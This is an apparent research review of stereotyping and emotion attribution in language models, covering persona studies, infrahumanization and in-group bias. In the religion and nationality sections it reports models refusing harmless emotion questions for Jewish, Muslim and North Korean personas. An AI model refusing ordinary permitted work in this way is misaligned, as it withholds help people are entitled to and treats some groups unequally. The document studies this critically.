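Newer models still rate groups differently on these scales. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, asked six recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to rate people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions. The models rated four warmth traits (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four competence traits (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition) from 1 to 5. The researchers asked each question five times.

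For every model and trait, the top and bottom regions differed by at least one point. The widest gap was 3 points, for ambition, in both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Each gap compares only the two most extreme regions, one of 561 possible pairs, and most regions are much closer together. The standard deviation, which reflects how far regions typically fall from the average, is a better guide to how much they differ. Averaged over the eight traits, it ranged from 0.43 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.66 for GLM-5.2.

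The models tended to rate regions with higher economic output, income and broadband access as more competent and slightly less warm. Their rankings were similar, with correlations between pairs of models of 0.80 to 0.94 for competence and 0.59 to 0.87 for warmth, and changed little when the researchers asked in English instead of Chinese. This similarity suggests that the models learned the pattern from similar text, and makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one company's training.

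These gaps look larger than the ones between sexual and gender groups, but the two studies aren't easy to compare. Ostrow and Lopez averaged over eleven words for each dimension, which evens out extreme scores, whereas the 3-point gap is for a single trait. A study of 34 groups is also more likely to include two that lie far apart than a study of seven. Developers may also train models to be careful about sexuality and pay less attention to prejudice between Chinese provinces.

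### How often a subject comes up

On a rating scale, a model has to rate whatever traits the researcher chose. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, instead asked ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and the base model of Llama 3 to list 50 characteristics for each of 87 social categories, such as genders, races and occupations. They sorted the answers into 14 dimensions, which covered about 90% of them. Warmth and competence together accounted for only 54% of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3. The remaining dimensions included health, appearance, beliefs and emotions.

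Emotions made up a small part of the lists, and the two chatbots mentioned them less often than people had in an earlier study of similar design:

| Source | Share of characteristics about emotion | How positive they were (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.6% | −0.06 |
| Llama 3 (base model) | 7.1% | 0.02 |
| Mixtral | 5.5% | 0.33 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 5.0% | 0.27 |

The chatbots described people's feelings much more positively than the human participants or the base model did. Alignment training is a likely reason, but these models come from different developers and differ in many other ways.

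The table averages over all 87 categories and counts every emotion word alike, from "angry" to "nostalgic", so it can't show whether some groups receive fewer secondary emotions than others. A researcher could investigate this by sorting the emotion words in the lists into primary and secondary ones, matching them for kindness and pleasantness, and counting how many of each kind a model produces for each group. This would take many lists per group, since emotions account for only two or three of the 50 characteristics in a typical list.

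A second paper by Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, distinguishes how often a dimension comes up for a group from its direction, meaning whether the group is described as high or low on it. Suppose a model lists 50 characteristics for each of two groups. For the first group, 20 concern competence, of which 15 are high ("skilled") and 5 are low ("incapable"). For the second, only 4 concern competence, 3 high and 1 low. If high words count as 1 and low words as −1, the average is 0.5 for both groups, so the direction is the same, but competence comes up five times as often for the first group.

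ChatGPT described Christians and Hindus as almost equally warm, with a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, but it mentioned warmth far more often for Christians, with a difference of 3.38. It described engineers and musicians as almost equally competent (0.07) but mentioned competence more often for engineers (1.36). Some of the other examples are weaker. Nicolas and Caliskan treat men and women as similar in the direction of their warmth because the difference was not statistically significant (p = .056), but it was a full standard deviation. Across all the categories, though, direction accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how often warmth came up and 6% of the variation in how often competence did.

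The same could happen with emotions. A model may give refugees and retired teachers the same high rating for feeling nostalgia, yet hardly ever mention nostalgia when it describes refugees without being asked about emotions. A questionnaire would show no difference between the two groups.

### The model's view or society's

Fiske's survey asks how society sees a group, partly because people speak more freely about other people's prejudices than about their own. Ostrow and Lopez kept this wording and told the models that they weren't interested in personal beliefs. A model that then gives nonbinary people a low rating may just be describing public opinion correctly, as a sociologist without any prejudice would.

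These ratings are good evidence that models have learned human stereotypes, but weaker evidence that models judge people by them. Di and colleagues instead interpret their ratings as the model's own agreement that a trait fits the people of a region. It's unclear how much the wording matters, since models are trained on a great deal of text about how people see others and have no personal acquaintance with the people they rate.

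Nicolas and Caliskan (2025), in *What Are Chatbots’ Stereotypes About?*, compared questions about personal and cultural stereotypes in a later version of their taxonomy, which added ChatGPT 4.5. Both kinds of question led to largely the same dimensions, although some dimensions came up more often with one wording than with the other. This finding concerns which subjects come up, so a model could discuss the same 14 subjects under both wordings and still rate a group lower when asked about society than when asked for its own view.

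There is better evidence that the associations reach beyond reports of public opinion. Nicolas and Caliskan found that the lists predicted how models told stories about the same groups. Ostrow and Lopez also asked for stories and character descriptions, without mentioning society in the prompts. The groups' relative competence in these texts still roughly followed the human survey, and all three models often used words about struggle for nonbinary people, bisexual people and lesbians. In one text, a village condemned a bisexual character as a deviant.

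Such stories may stereotype a group as defined by its hardships, as Ostrow and Lopez argue, but they hardly deny that its members can suffer. They may also be realistic, since writers often give minority characters hostile neighbours to criticize the neighbours. A clearer test would ask the same model both questions about the same groups, then add a task that asks for neither view. If a group scores low only when the question mentions society, the model is probably reporting a stereotype. If the gap remains in all three tasks, that explanation becomes much less likely.

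### Why low competence is not low agency

Low competence scores for poorer regions or nonbinary people do not show low agency in the sense used in research on mind attribution, where the word means the more basic capacity to think, plan and act at all. The two are easy to confuse because Nicolas and Caliskan give "agency" as another name for competence, and Di and colleagues include it in their definition of competence.

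A shopkeeper who orders the wrong stock every season and goes bankrupt isn't competent, but he has as much agency as a successful shopkeeper. He makes plans, remembers what he paid, worries about his debts and knows that he shouldn't cheat his suppliers. Competence is how well a person carries out his intentions, so someone who rates him very low on it still assumes that he has some agency.

Agency and competence ratings also depend on different things. A judge may rate people from a poor province as less competent because they have had less schooling, without doubting that they can plan. Morality is part of agency in Gray and colleagues' results, but part of warmth in the stereotype content model. A group with a reputation for well-planned fraud might therefore score high on competence and low on warmth, and its agency score would depend on whether the judge was thinking of the planning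 or the dishonesty.

*Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021) had a similar problem when it mapped groups by warmth and competence, using the words in a collection of stereotypes. Words such as "dangerous" and "violent" are negative, but they imply that people can act on their goals. People from African countries, described in the collection as "poor" and "uneducated", scored low on competence, although neither word implies that a person can't think or plan.

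Doubting someone's competence can lead to different treatment than doubting their agency. An employer who thinks a worker is incompetent may refuse to promote him but still hold him fully responsible for his mistakes. An employer who doubts the worker's agency may excuse the mistakes but also feel entitled to make decisions for him. Warmth also differs from experience, since a person who is cold towards others can still feel pain and grief.

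Ambition is the closest to agency of the eight traits in Di and colleagues' questionnaire, because *Machine Theory of Mind* found that "has goals and ambitions" groups with memory and reasoning. The six models also separated the regions most on ambition. But a low ambition rating can describe people who are content with what they have and could make other plans if they wanted to.

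## Experiments on which emotions models assign to which groups

Researchers use rating scales to ask a model about a group in general. In another kind of experiment, they describe something that happened to one person, state which group that person belongs to, and ask the model to name the main emotion the person would feel. They change only the group and compare the answers.

Most of these experiments take their events from the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR). In the 1990s, nearly 3,000 students in 37 countries described times when they felt anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, guilt or shame. The first five are primary emotions, and guilt and shame are secondary. Many of the roughly 7,600 events are a sentence long, such as "When I had a serious argument with a dear person".

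The design differs from the tests for human judges in two ways. People in those tests can attribute both anger and shame to the same person, but the models have to name a single emotion. If a model answers "anger" for one rejected job applicant and "sadness" for another, we can't tell whether it would also attribute shame to either of them. The prompts also use persona instructions such as "You are a woman", so the model answers as the person in the story instead of judging her from outside.

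### Anger for men and sadness for women

Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, gave 7,586 events to GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all now old models. Each model answered as a man and as a woman, with three wordings of the persona prompt. This produced 227,580 answers, of which 212,936 remained after the researchers removed those longer than one word.

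The models named anger 13,173 times for men and 7,042 times for women, and sadness 6,886 times for men and 10,635 times for women. The largest Llama 2 model had the widest gap in anger, with 3,270 for men and 645 for women. Mistral's gap was much smaller, with 3,109 for men and 2,608 for women. For the argument with a dear person, the smallest Llama 2 model gave anger for a man and sadness for a woman. The woman who originally reported this event had felt anger.

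The researchers tested whether the models were reflecting real differences by limiting Llama 2 13B to the seven ISEAR emotions and comparing its answers with the emotions people had reported. The model overused anger for men and sadness for women, in line with the stereotype. When answering as a man, it identified 93% of the anger events, but only 51% of its "anger" answers were correct. When answering as a woman, it identified 98% of the sadness events, but only 46% of its "sadness" answers were correct.

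Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argue that the shift from anger to sadness takes agency away from women, because anger makes people want to act and sadness is closer to helplessness. But in research on mind attribution, agency means capacities such as planning, which a sad person still has. The models may expect women to protest less without treating them as less able to plan. Since anger and sadness are both primary emotions, the study's main finding doesn't show whether models attribute fewer complex emotions to women.

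### Religion and refusals

Most of the same team then applied the design to religion in *Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024). They collected about three million answers from seven models. The personas were devout, practising and "cultural" Buddhists, Catholics, Hindus, Jews, Muslims and Protestants, plus one non-religious person.

Llama 2 13B refused 55.61% of the prompts with Jewish personas and 31.75% of those with Muslim personas, compared with 8.51% for Protestants and almost none for the non-religious persona. The researchers call this exaggerated safety, since the prompts only asked how someone would feel about an ordinary event. Newer models refused much less often. Llama 3 8B refused 7.70% of the prompts with Jewish personas, Llama 3 70B refused 0.04%, and GPT-4o refused none.

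Some models also answered with religious vocabulary. Llama 3 8B often gave "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining, for Jews, and "krodha", a Sanskrit word for anger, for Hindus. Llama 2 often gave "ahimsa", the principle of non-violence, for Hindus. In one explanation, Llama 3 8B described "kavod" as a feeling of shame, although the Hebrew word means honour. Anyone sorting these answers into primary and secondary emotions has to translate them first. Krodha belongs with anger, but ahimsa isn't an emotion. Dropping every unfamiliar word would remove a large share of the answers for Hindus and very few for Catholics.

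Religions also teach their followers to cultivate particular feelings, so some differences may reflect those teachings. Buddhism encourages compassion, and the models constantly assigned it to Buddhists. But they seldom assigned them joy or equanimity, which Buddhism values equally, so the pattern looks more like stereotyping than a reflection of Buddhist teachings.

### Nationality personas

Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, tested Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Mistral and GPT-4o-mini with personas from 110 countries, 22 in each of five United Nations regions. Overall, the models attributed more shame to Asia-Pacific personas and more fear, joy and disappointment to African ones. They attributed more embarrassment and regret to Western European personas, and more frustration and disgust to Eastern European ones.

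In one example, the prompt described a "heated discussion with spouse concerning new house". Llama 3.2 gave the emotion as shame for a Chinese persona, referring to Confucian values of family unity, and as anxiety for an American persona, mentioning only worry about the relationship and the outcome.

Of the 400 comparisons between regions, 380 were statistically significant, but with so many answers, even small differences are. One exception concerns the main finding, because shame in Gemma's answers did not differ significantly between African and Asia-Pacific personas. The stereotype of Asian shame therefore doesn't fully describe that model.

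Refusals were a problem here too. Llama 3.2 refused 27.1% of the prompts with a North Korean persona, including one about a father's return home after a long illness. It mostly refused prompts about family and friends, which probably involve guilt and shame more often than events such as encountering a snake. The remaining answers may therefore undercount secondary emotions for the countries with the most refusals.

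The researchers also limited the models to the seven ISEAR emotions and compared the answers with those of people from 16 countries. Agreement was high for joy (85% to 98%) and sadness (75% to 95%), but much lower and more variable for shame, from 20% for Australia and the United States to 65% for Malawi. Each percentage covers only the events for which people had reported that emotion. A model that answered "shame" for every Malawian event would score 100%, so a high score can come from answering "shame" too often.

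### The writer's country and the persona's

*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) paired events from 15 countries with personas from all 15 to separate the effect of the persona from that of the event. If models attribute more shame to a Chinese persona, for example, the persona may be the cause, or the events that Chinese students described may have involved more shame. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, produced 472,500 answers.

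The writer's country affected accuracy much more than the persona did. GPT-4o's average accuracy ranged only from 72% to 75% across the personas, but from 62% for events written by Chinese students to 80% for those written by Austrians and Malawians. A Chinese persona raised accuracy on the Chinese events to 67%, which was still below the average for every other country. Translation may explain some of this difficulty, because the study used only English versions of the events.

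Two personas can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Turdubaeva and Lee found that the models gave Chinese personas a larger share of shame and identified guilt more accurately for people from individualistic societies. The models also confused guilt with shame more often than any other pair of emotions.

This confusion matters for stereotypes but not for infrahumanization, because replacing one secondary emotion with another leaves the number of secondary emotions unchanged. The models also often called shame "sadness", which is more relevant because it replaces a secondary emotion with a primary one. If they did so more for some nationalities than for others, that would be closer to infrahumanization, but the study reports it only as a general tendency.

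### Frustration and the range of emotions

*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (Okawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer list of 135 emotion words. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each word without naming it. Llama 3.1 405B then read each scenario and completed a sentence such as "As a Black person, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". When the prompt included no persona, Llama chose the intended word 15.2% of the time and the correct one of six broad emotion families, such as anger or joy, 87.1% of the time.

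Llama recognised emotions less accurately when it played Black, female, low-income or less educated personas than when it played White, male, high-income or highly educated ones. Its accuracy fell further when a persona combined attributes from the first group. When Llama played a low-income White man, 57.2% of the scenarios it labelled as fear were about fear, compared with 46.2% when it played a low-income Black woman. When it played a physically disabled person, it labelled 26.5% of emotions "frustration".

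This narrows the range of emotions. Someone who responds to a theft, a delayed train and a friend's success with the same frustration seems to have a less varied emotional life than someone who responds with fear, impatience and envy. A novelist who wrote every disabled character this way would be oversimplifying them, even if frustration were sometimes the right word.

But range is different from kind. A character who feels guilt about everything has a narrow emotional life made up of a complex emotion, while one who moves between fear, anger, joy and surprise has a wider range of primary ones. Infrahumanization concerns only the kind. Okawa and colleagues list the emotions that Llama chose more often for one persona than for another, and these can be sorted by kind:

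| Personas compared | More often for the first | More often for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Man and woman | None listed | Jealousy (secondary) |
| American and Asian | Embarrassment (secondary) | Shame (secondary) |
| Able-bodied and disabled | Excitement, anxiety | Hope (secondary), frustration, loneliness |
| High and low income | Excitement | Happiness (primary), hope (secondary), frustration |
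| More and less educated | Grief, disappointment (secondary), anxiety | Happiness (primary) |

The unlabelled emotions are harder to classify. Only the last row looks like infrahumanization, with disappointment for educated people and plain happiness for less educated ones. But the disabled and low-income personas received more hope, a standard secondary emotion.

It is also unclear whose feelings the experiment measures. The prompt asks what emotion the persona sees in a situation that may involve someone else. A wrong answer could mean that the model portrays disabled people as frustrated, or as poor at recognizing other people's emotions, which is an aspect of agency. Mentioning a disability may also make the word "frustration" more likely simply because it often appears in writing about disability.

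The researchers also built a tree of emotions for each of 26 personas. An emotion such as optimism goes under joy if the model tends to consider joy likely whenever it considers optimism likely, but not the other way round. The model recognised emotions more accurately when using personas with larger and deeper trees (a correlation of 0.84). This might suggest that the model represents some groups' feelings in less detail. However, a model that keeps repeating one emotion word will tend to have both a simpler tree and more wrong answers, so the two measures aren't independent evidence.

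In a comparison of Llama with 60 people, Black participants and Llama's Black personas both tended to read fear as anger. But women did better than men, whereas Llama did better when playing a man. The sample included only 16 Black and two Asian participants, too few to show whether Llama's racial differences match those among people.

### Sorting the answers into primary and secondary emotions

None of these studies set out to test infrahumanization, but several published enough figures for a rough check. These are the combined totals for the five models in the gender study:

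| Emotion | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Disgust | 4,466 | 4,152 |
| **Primary total** | **39,544** | **40,938** |
| Guilt | 5,967 | 6,420 |
| Shame | 5,053 | 4,933 |
| Embarrassment | 4,737 | 5,511 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Regret | 3,631 | 2,611 |
| Disappointment | 5,567 | 6,441 |
| **Secondary total** | **28,230** | **27,308** |

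The large differences in anger, sadness and pride almost disappear when emotions are grouped as primary or secondary. Leaving out frustration, secondary emotions make up 42% of these answers for men and 40% for women. The models gave frustration to men 9,419 times and to women 5,990 times, so even this small gap depends on how it is classified. Counting it as secondary widens the gap to 49% against 45%, while counting it as primary makes both shares 37%.

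The test in which Llama 2 13B chose among the seven ISEAR emotions avoids this problem. The model identified an average of 52% of the guilt and shame events when playing a man and 47.5% when playing a woman. For the five primary emotions, the averages were 77.6% and 72.2%. The model did slightly worse as a woman on both kinds of emotion, by 4.5 and 5.4 percentage points. With men as the comparison group, the infrahumanization index is therefore 4.5 − 5.4 = −0.9 percentage points, or practically zero.

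The nationality study allows the same calculation. This table uses the averages across its four models:

| Persona | Shame | Guilt | Average of the five primary emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 65% | 78% | 76% |
| India | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| United States | 20% | 79% | 72% |
| Australia | 20% | 87% | 67% |
| China | 34% | 47% | 61% |

With Americans as the comparison group, the index is negative for Malawi (−19 points), India (−6) and China (−2), so the models don't seem to deny these groups secondary emotions. With Australians, it is still negative for Malawi (−10) but positive for India (3) and China (7). A real tendency to see non-Western people as less human shouldn't depend on which of two rich English-speaking countries they are compared with.

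In the religion study, GPT-4o assigns complex emotions to Buddhists more often than to Catholics, Hindus, Jews or Muslims only if compassion is counted. Guilt, shame, regret, gratitude and compassion together account for about 63% of its answers for Buddhists and 27% to 31% for the other four groups. Compassion alone makes up 42% of the answers for Buddhists. Without it, the remaining four emotions account for 21% of the answers for Buddhists and 24% to 29% for the other groups.

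Compassion is also one of the kindest emotions, so the result depends heavily on whether the word lists are balanced for kindness. A full index can't be calculated from the published counts, because they cover only the 25 most common emotions, which for GPT-4o don't include anger.

### More shame for some minority groups

Infrahumanization theory predicts that people attribute less guilt, shame and hope to an out-group. But language models often attribute more guilt or shame to groups that are minorities in Western countries.

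The models attributed shame more often to some religious minorities, as well as to Chinese and other Asian personas. Llama 2 7B answered "shame" to about 42% of the prompts for devout Jews, compared with 11% for devout Catholics. GPT-4o attributed shame to Hindus almost three times as often as to Catholics, though it seldom used the word for either. Mistral attributed guilt to Hindus about five times as often as to Catholics. Llama 3.1 also tended to label negative emotions as guilt when given a Hindu persona.

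These results fit stereotyping better than infrahumanization. If the models generally denied minorities complex emotions, they would assign them less guilt and less shame. Instead, they seem to associate each group with a particular feeling: Asian people with shame, Buddhists with compassion and disabled people with frustration. Assigning a group more shame treats its members as people who can judge themselves by a moral standard, though it can still be demeaning, since it may suggest that they have more to be ashamed of or care too much about what others think.

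Guilt made up 16% of the emotions GPT-4o assigned to Catholics, 15% for Protestants and 13% for Jews, but 10% for Muslims, 7% for Hindus and 2% for Buddhists. If Christians are the in-group, this looks like infrahumanization. However, regret shows nearly the reverse pattern, with 9% for Muslims and 2% for Catholics. Guilt and regret together make up a little under 19% for both Catholics and Muslims, so the model seems to have used different words for similar feelings.

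In the nationality study, models assigned more fear and joy to African personas and more embarrassment and regret to Western European ones. This pattern comes closest to the contrast infrahumanization theory predicts. But the models also assigned more disappointment to African personas, and the comparison covers only each model's ten most common emotions, so including less common ones such as hope or nostalgia could change the result.

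### The missing test

No published study appears to have compared how language models assign primary and secondary emotions to different groups. The re-sorted figures are a weak substitute, because the models could name only one emotion at a time and the researchers didn't choose the events or words for this comparison. ISEAR's two secondary emotions are both unpleasant, so tests limited to its list can't show whether models attribute hope or pride less often to some groups.

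The newer *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) comes close to testing this. It compares models with human cultural norms for "socially engaging" emotions, which include guilt and shame, and for "disengaging" ones. But it groups emotions by how they relate people to one another, not by whether people think animals have them. For example, it counts friendly feelings as engaging, though many dog owners would say their dogs have them.

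*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) measures how demographic personas change the predicted strength of eight basic emotions, which don't include guilt, shame or hope. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) compares in-groups with out-groups, but the prompt names the emotion and the model predicts only how strongly a person feels it. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) gives models personas that differ in race, gender and age and measures their emotional reactions to true and false headlines.

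The missing experiment would need only small changes to the existing design. A model could read each event and rate how strongly the person feels each emotion on a balanced list of primary and secondary emotions, with only the person's group changing. Because the model would rate each emotion separately, a higher rating for anger would not force a lower one for shame. The prompt would also describe the person in the third person, so the model would judge someone else, as participants did in the original studies.

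## Experiments that give the model a group identity

Studies of infrahumanization compare how people see their own group with how they see other groups, but a language model belongs to no human group. Researchers have dealt with this in three ways. Some assign the model a group with a persona prompt, some have it finish sentences that begin with "We are" and "They are", and others drop the in-group and compare each human group with "a person" of unstated background.

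### Perceivers and experiencers

Hou and colleagues came closest to the original design by assigning a group to both the judge (the "perceiver") and the person being judged (the "experiencer"). For example, they might tell the model that it is a white person and that an Asian American is describing a situation in which they felt guilt. The model then reads the description and rates how much guilt the person felt, from 0 to 100.

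The 6,050 descriptions came from an existing collection in which people recalled events that had made them feel anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, surprise, guilt, shame, pride, trust, relief or boredom. The groups were White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people (referred to by 18 names, such as "a Caucasian" and "a Latina"), people from 21 countries, and members of five religions. Hou and colleagues paired every perceiver with every experiencer in the same category and repeated this with seven versions of the prompt. Three of these told the model more firmly to stay in character, and others changed the rating scale or the wording of the story. Each of the four open models answered about 37 million prompts.

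The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair over all events and arranged the averages in a matrix, with a row for each perceiver and a column for each experiencer. Here is a small matrix with invented numbers:

| Perceiver | Christian experiencer | Muslim experiencer | Hindu experiencer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Muslim | 62 | 78 | 64 |
| Hindu | 62 | 60 | 76 |

The three same-group cells average 78 and the six different-group cells average 62, a gap of 16 points. Hou and colleagues divide the gap by the standard deviation of the cells. In this example the standard deviation is 7.7, so the gap score is 16 / 7.7 = 2.1.

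The matrix separates favouritism from a general view of a group. If the model predicted stronger emotions for Hindus regardless of the perceiver, the whole Hindu column would rise, but the same-group and different-group averages would rise equally and the gap between them would stay at 16. For race, the two averages would not rise quite equally, because there are six names for Hispanic people and only three for Asian people, but this imbalance is too small to explain the larger gaps.

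### From gap scores to points

The gap scores averaged over all categories and prompts differed greatly between the models. The last three columns cover only race, with the default prompt:

| Model | Average gap score | Gap score for race | Standard deviation of the cells | Gap for race in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.11 | 1.73 | 15.37 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.20 | 1.16 | 4.46 | 5.2 |
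| Mistral 7B | 0.77 | 0.58 | 1.13 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 | 0.66 | 1.14 | 0.8 |

For the same events, the smaller Llama model predicted emotions about 27 points weaker, more than a quarter of the scale, when the perceiver and the experiencer belonged to different racial groups. Mistral's gap score of 0.58 standard deviations amounts to less than one point, because Mistral gave nearly the same rating to every pair. A gap score in standard deviations can therefore make a trivial difference look important.

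The larger Llama model showed almost no gap. Its scores for religion were mostly close to zero. With the two strictest persona prompts, they fell below zero, to −1.20 and −1.05, which means it predicted slightly weaker emotions for people of the perceiver's own religion. The striking result comes mainly from one small model. Two models from the same family are too few to show that larger models generally have smaller gaps.

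The smaller Llama model's ratings also followed real conflicts. Its lowest average for any pair of nationalities, about 11 out of 100, was for a Palestinian perceiver and an Israeli experiencer. It also gave low ratings when a Ukrainian perceiver judged a Russian. White perceivers gave the highest ratings overall and Black perceivers the lowest. Asian experiencers received the lowest ratings and Hispanic ones the highest, especially "a Latina", which may reflect the stereotype that women are emotional. The results for race are less reliable with the two strictest persona prompts, because refusals affected 43% and 54% of the events.

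### What the same data could reveal about complex emotions

Hou and colleagues call their result an empathy gap. Infrahumanization would lower a model's ratings of an outsider's guilt but not fear, whereas a model that rates both 27 points lower is treating the outsider's feelings as weaker in general. The published results, including the appendix, combine all twelve emotions, so they aren't evidence of infrahumanization.

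Their design could test for infrahumanization without new prompts. At least 1,000 of the events involve guilt, shame or pride, which are secondary emotions, and many more involve primary emotions such as fear, sadness and joy. A researcher could build one matrix for each kind of emotion and subtract the gap for primary emotions from the gap for secondary emotions, as in the infrahumanization index.

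If both gaps were 27 points, the result would be zero, and the empathy gap would be unrelated to whether an emotion is complex. A gap of 27 points for secondary emotions and 5 for primary ones would give a result of 22, which would look much more like infrahumanization. The calculation has to use points because dividing each matrix by its own standard deviation could make a one-point gap look as large as a 27-point gap.

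The emotions being compared would still have to match in kindness and pleasantness, so guilt and shame are better compared with fear and sadness than with anger and disgust. Pride would have to be compared with a pleasant primary emotion such as joy. The collection doesn't include hope or nostalgia. Because the prompt names the emotion, the ratings can show that a model predicts weaker guilt for outsiders, but not that it would fail to mention guilt unprompted.

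### Completing "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 models without assigning them a group. The researchers generated 2,000 sentences with each model, half beginning "We are" and half beginning "They are". A separate program classified every sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

In the 56 models that could continue a bare "We are", the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are" than after "We are". For example, if 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, odds 93% higher would mean that about 45% of the "We are" sentences were positive. The researchers found a similar pattern in sentences people wrote on the web, where the figures were 68% and 70%.

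It is hard to tell who "we" refers to in these sentences. One model wrote as a group of talented young people, and another apologized for an inconvenience, like a company answering a complaint. "We" and "they" also appear in different kinds of writing, since organizations often use "we are" to advertise themselves. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) checked for this in the study's preprint by controlling for topic in 51 models. The preference for "we" remained in 44 models and the hostility towards "they" in 37.

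A more informative check kept the group the same and changed only the pronoun. The researchers had the smallest version of GPT-2 continue "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and did the same for men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students. The differences between the "we" and "they" continuations were similar to those without a named group. A stereotype about women can't explain why a model writes more favourably about women after "we" than after "they".

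However, classifying sentences as positive or negative measures intergroup preference, which a test of infrahumanization has to rule out. "They are ashamed of what they did" would probably count as negative, although it attributes a secondary emotion and a conscience to "them". "We are happy" would count as positive but contains only a primary emotion. Hu and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could use balanced lists to count primary and secondary emotion words in the existing sentences. Sentences that name a group would be the most useful, because "they" can also refer to things that don't feel guilt or hope, such as shoes or jellyfish.

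Further training can also change a model's in-group. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 and two other model families on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher after "They are". Afterward, the figures were 361% and 550%. The GPT-2 trained on Republican posts completed one sentence with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". Without being told that it was a Republican, it had learned to continue text the way Republicans on Twitter do, including their use of "we".

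### Newer models and political personas

*Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) combined the sentence beginnings with persona prompts. Its five models, which include GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1, are newer than most of those in the previous study but no longer current. Each model wrote sentences without a persona, as a conservative, and as a liberal. GPT-4.1 then scored all the sentences, including its own, from 0 to 100 for solidarity with the in-group or hostility towards the out-group.

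Both personas made the models more hostile. GPT-4.1's hostility score was 45.2 without a persona, 68.6 as a liberal and 87.2 as a conservative. Llama-3.1 scored 63.6 without a persona, 91.4 as a liberal and 94.7 as a conservative. Conservative personas were more hostile than liberal personas in every model, while liberal personas generally expressed at least as much solidarity with their own side. When the prompt named the opposing party as the target, hostility rose by another 9.1% on average for liberal personas and 7.7% for conservative personas.

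Two of the word comparisons are more relevant to the attribution of minds. "Guilt" and "shame" appeared more often in text by liberal personas than in text by conservative ones, but this comparison combines sentences about "us" and "them", so it can't show whether the liberal personas were confessing guilt, accusing their opponents of it or denying it.

When the models had no persona, the words most closely associated with "we" included "dreaming", "longing", "imagining" and "souls", while the words for "they" included "lovely", "gorgeous", "shiny" and "bobbing". Many of the sentences with "they" were probably about objects, since people are rarely described as "bobbing", so the contrast between inner life and appearance may not show that the models attribute less experience to other people. To test that, the comparison would need to be limited to sentences in which "they" clearly refers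 to people.

In a follow-up, *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) searched four older open models for the connections that contribute most to the difference between "we" and "they". They found no single set of connections responsible for it. In Llama 3 8B, only a third of the 300 most important connections for positive text about the in-group were also among the 300 most important for negative text about the out-group. Disrupting the top 1% of connections reduced the measured difference by 3% to 36%, depending on the model, but also damaged the models' general command of language. The researchers claim only that the models' output resembles that of people with social identities, not that models have such identities.

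*Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025), a commentary on the work by Hu and colleagues, includes the same reservation in its title. A model can act as if it belongs to one group in one conversation and to a different group in the next.

### Agreement with each side's values

*I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether an assigned identity mainly makes a model favour its own group or reject the other. ChatGPT was given individualist personas in English, German and French, and collectivist ones in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It then rated its agreement with individualist and collectivist statements. On average across the study, the shift away from the other side's values was three times as large as the shift towards the persona's own.

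Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, repeated the test with American politics. GPT-4o rated six Republican and six Democratic statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), first with no assigned identity and then as a Republican or a Democrat. The researchers concluded that bias against the out-group was at least as strong as bias in favour of the in-group.

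This comparison is misleading if the model starts near one end of the scale. Without an identity, GPT-4o already agreed with the Democratic statements at 2.43, so becoming a Democrat could raise its agreement by only 0.57. The last column divides each shift by the largest shift that the scale allowed:

| Identity | Statements | Before | After | Share of the possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | −1.53 | 0.90 | 54% |
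| Republican | Democratic | 2.43 | −0.54 | 55% |
| Democrat | Democratic | 2.43 | 2.84 | 72% |
| Democrat | Republican | −1.53 | −2.54 | 69% |

Measured this way, the shifts towards the in-group and away from the out-group are almost equal. The same limit may explain part of the threefold difference in the cultural study, if ChatGPT already agreed with many of the persona's own values.

The persona prompts also stated what the persona believed. The Republican prompt, for example, said that the government should provide fewer services and leave more to the free market. A model that then agrees less with a statement in favour of regulating companies is following its instructions. When the researchers used only the party label or only the stated beliefs, the answers shifted in the same direction but much less.

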